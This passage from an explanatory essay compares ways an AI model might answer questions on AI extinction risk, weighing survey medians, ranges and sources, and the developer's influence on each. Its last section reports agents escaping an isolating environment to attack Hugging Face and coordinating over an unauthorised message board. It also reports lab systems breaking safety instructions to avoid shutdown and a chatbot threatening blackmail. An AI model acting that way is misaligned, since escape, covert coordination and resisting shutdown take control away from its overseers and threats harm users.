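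These connections matter more for the synthesis reports than for the surveys. A synthesis report consists of its authors' judgments, so if the same person leads two of them, the same mistake can appear in both. The organisers of a survey choose the questions and the people to invite, but the numbers come from the respondents. One person working on both ESPAI and the superforecasters' project therefore doesn't make the 1,321 researchers who answered ESPAI's question less independent of the superforecasters.

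Projects with the same funder produced medians of 0.38% and 25%, which is also hard to reconcile with the funder wanting a particular number. The funder could still affect all of the projects by paying for questions about extinction instead of, say, unemployment.

People who work on the same source may also disagree. Thomas Dietterich, who criticized ESPAI's questions, was a senior adviser for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

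The best-supported agreement among the sources is therefore modest. Several largely separate groups of informed people consider extinction or a comparable disaster possible, and few of them dismiss it. They could all be making the same mistake, but their agreement doesn't depend on a single author or institution.

### Quoting one median

An assistant could answer the user's question in one sentence:

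> In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment.

This is accurate and easy to remember, but it answers a broader question than the user asked, and the user can't tell that other groups gave much lower or higher figures.

It also gives the developer a lot of influence, because the highest median in the table is 66 times the lowest. Developers could reduce this problem by publishing which source their assistant will quote, and why, before the next results come out.

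Because the sentence includes the year, it will never become false. It can still become outdated, as this one already has.

### Giving a range and its sources

A longer answer could show how the estimates differ:

> Nobody knows. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among experienced forecasters and 3% among AI experts. Other surveys asked about broader outcomes. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. In 2026, a group of AI safety leaders gave 25%, but that included causes other than AI.

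The user can check every number in this answer and see that the numbers refer to different events. But the answer takes longer to read, and some users will remember only the figure that confirms what they already thought. It also understates the disagreement between individuals, since the safety leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

A developer has less room to influence this answer, because anyone who knows the field would notice a missing source. The order of the estimates could still matter, since a user who reads 25% first may see the lower figures as exceptions. Starting with the estimates that best match the question avoids an arbitrary order.

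The answer is harder to keep current than a single median because any of its four figures could become outdated. The assistant also has to check descriptions of its sources against one another. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in the tournament, but the correct numbers are 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Grace and colleagues report that 88 superforecasters answered the extinction question, so there must have been more than 80.

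Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the published summary of the safety leaders' survey, and the organisers then checked its claims. If Claude cites that summary, it is relying partly on an earlier version of itself, so it should take the figures from the tables rather than repeat the summary's interpretation.

### Giving reasons without a number

An assistant could also explain the disagreement and leave out the estimates:

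Experts disagree about whether AI will be able to escape human control, whether it would tend to do so, and whether people would give it the opportunity. The most worried expect AI to overtake human abilities within decades and doubt that anyone will be able to control it reliably. Sceptics expect the world to change more slowly, and some expect smaller disasters to make governments act in time.

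The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some panelists in Wave 9 of LEAP expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity.

When estimates are far apart, the reasons behind them can be more informative than the numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried participants' estimate was 167 times the sceptics', but a user who hears only the figures doesn't learn what either group believes about AI.

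However, the user asked how likely extinction is and can't learn that from this answer. A reader could conclude that the chance is one in two or one in a million.

The developer's influence is also harder to detect here than in an answer with figures. An assistant could present the best argument for one side and a weak one for the other, and the user would have no published number to check the answer against. Testers could look for this by asking both experts who are worried about AI risk and experts who are sceptical of it whether the answer describes their views fairly.

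This answer will probably stay current the longest, because the main points of disagreement change more slowly than the estimates. It would need revision if, for example, researchers found a reliable way to control highly capable AI.

### Giving the assistant's own estimate

Some users will want to know what the assistant itself thinks:

> I estimate about a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, but I could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. I chose a figure between the medians of experienced forecasters (0.38%) and AI experts (3%) in a 2022 tournament. I have no record of accurate forecasts on questions like this, and the company that built me has an interest in the answer.

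The 1% here is an illustration, rounded from the geometric mean of the two medians, √(0.38 × 3) ≈ 1.1%, which differs from each median by the same ratio. The ordinary average is 1.7%. Both methods are reasonable, so the choice between them is arbitrary, yet it changes the estimate by more than a third.

This direct answer could help someone who has to make a decision and doesn't want to compare several surveys. But the estimate adds no information to the two medians, so the user loses little if the assistant reports the medians instead.

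This answer is the most open to the developer's influence, even though it discloses the conflict of interest. Without the explanation, a user couldn't tell why the assistant chose 1%. The models in Kauk's study typically gave 10% for a broader outcome, so an assistant that doesn't start from named sources may well give a much higher figure.

The estimate could also change whenever the developer releases a new model. According to Axios, researchers at Anthropic publicly warned in September 2026 that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. If the next version of Claude gave a higher estimate, users couldn't tell whether the increase came from new evidence or from the opinions of Anthropic's staff.

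For most users, the range with its sources is the best default, because they can check all of it. The assistant can explain why the estimates differ if they ask. If there is room for only one sentence, the XPT's two medians and their date would answer the question more directly than ESPAI's 5%. An assistant should give its own estimate only when asked, and should show how it arrived at the number.

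### A question about what AI agents have already done

A user might instead ask, "Have AI agents acted against instructions?" One well-documented case is enough to answer yes, so the assistant should look for the best and most recent evidence of how agents have behaved, not a summary of expert opinion.

The synthesis reports support answering yes, but their examples are mostly older and milder. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory experiments and an early version of a chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten and hack them. The UN Panel's report of 1 July 2026 mentions laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

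News of the attack on Hugging Face broke later that month, so the Panel's report, then only about three weeks old, did not include the most important example. An assistant that always preferred the most authoritative synthesis would still be telling users mainly about laboratory tests.

For this question, METR's August investigation of the attack should outrank both synthesis reports. It should also outrank OpenAI's account, because OpenAI has an interest in how people see the incident. News articles are useful for finding such investigations, but they can repeat outdated conclusions. In September, Axios cited the *International AI Safety Report* for the claim that "today's systems" can't cause humanity to lose control, although the Report was seven months old. The same article did mention recent cases of agents acting maliciously.

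A good answer could be short:

> Yes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment meant to isolate them and attacked another company, Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found that many of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board.

The answer describes what the agents did because "against instructions" is ambiguous. It could mean breaking an explicit order or getting around a barrier that nobody told the agents to respect. Users who know what happened can decide for themselves whether it was against instructions.

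Primary reports lose this advantage when the user asks how often agents misbehave. Investigators study incidents because they are serious or unusual, so a collection of incident reports can't show what share of agents misbehave. Measuring that share requires systematic tests or monitoring of many ordinary tasks, and a synthesis report that compares such studies would be a better source than an account of one attack.
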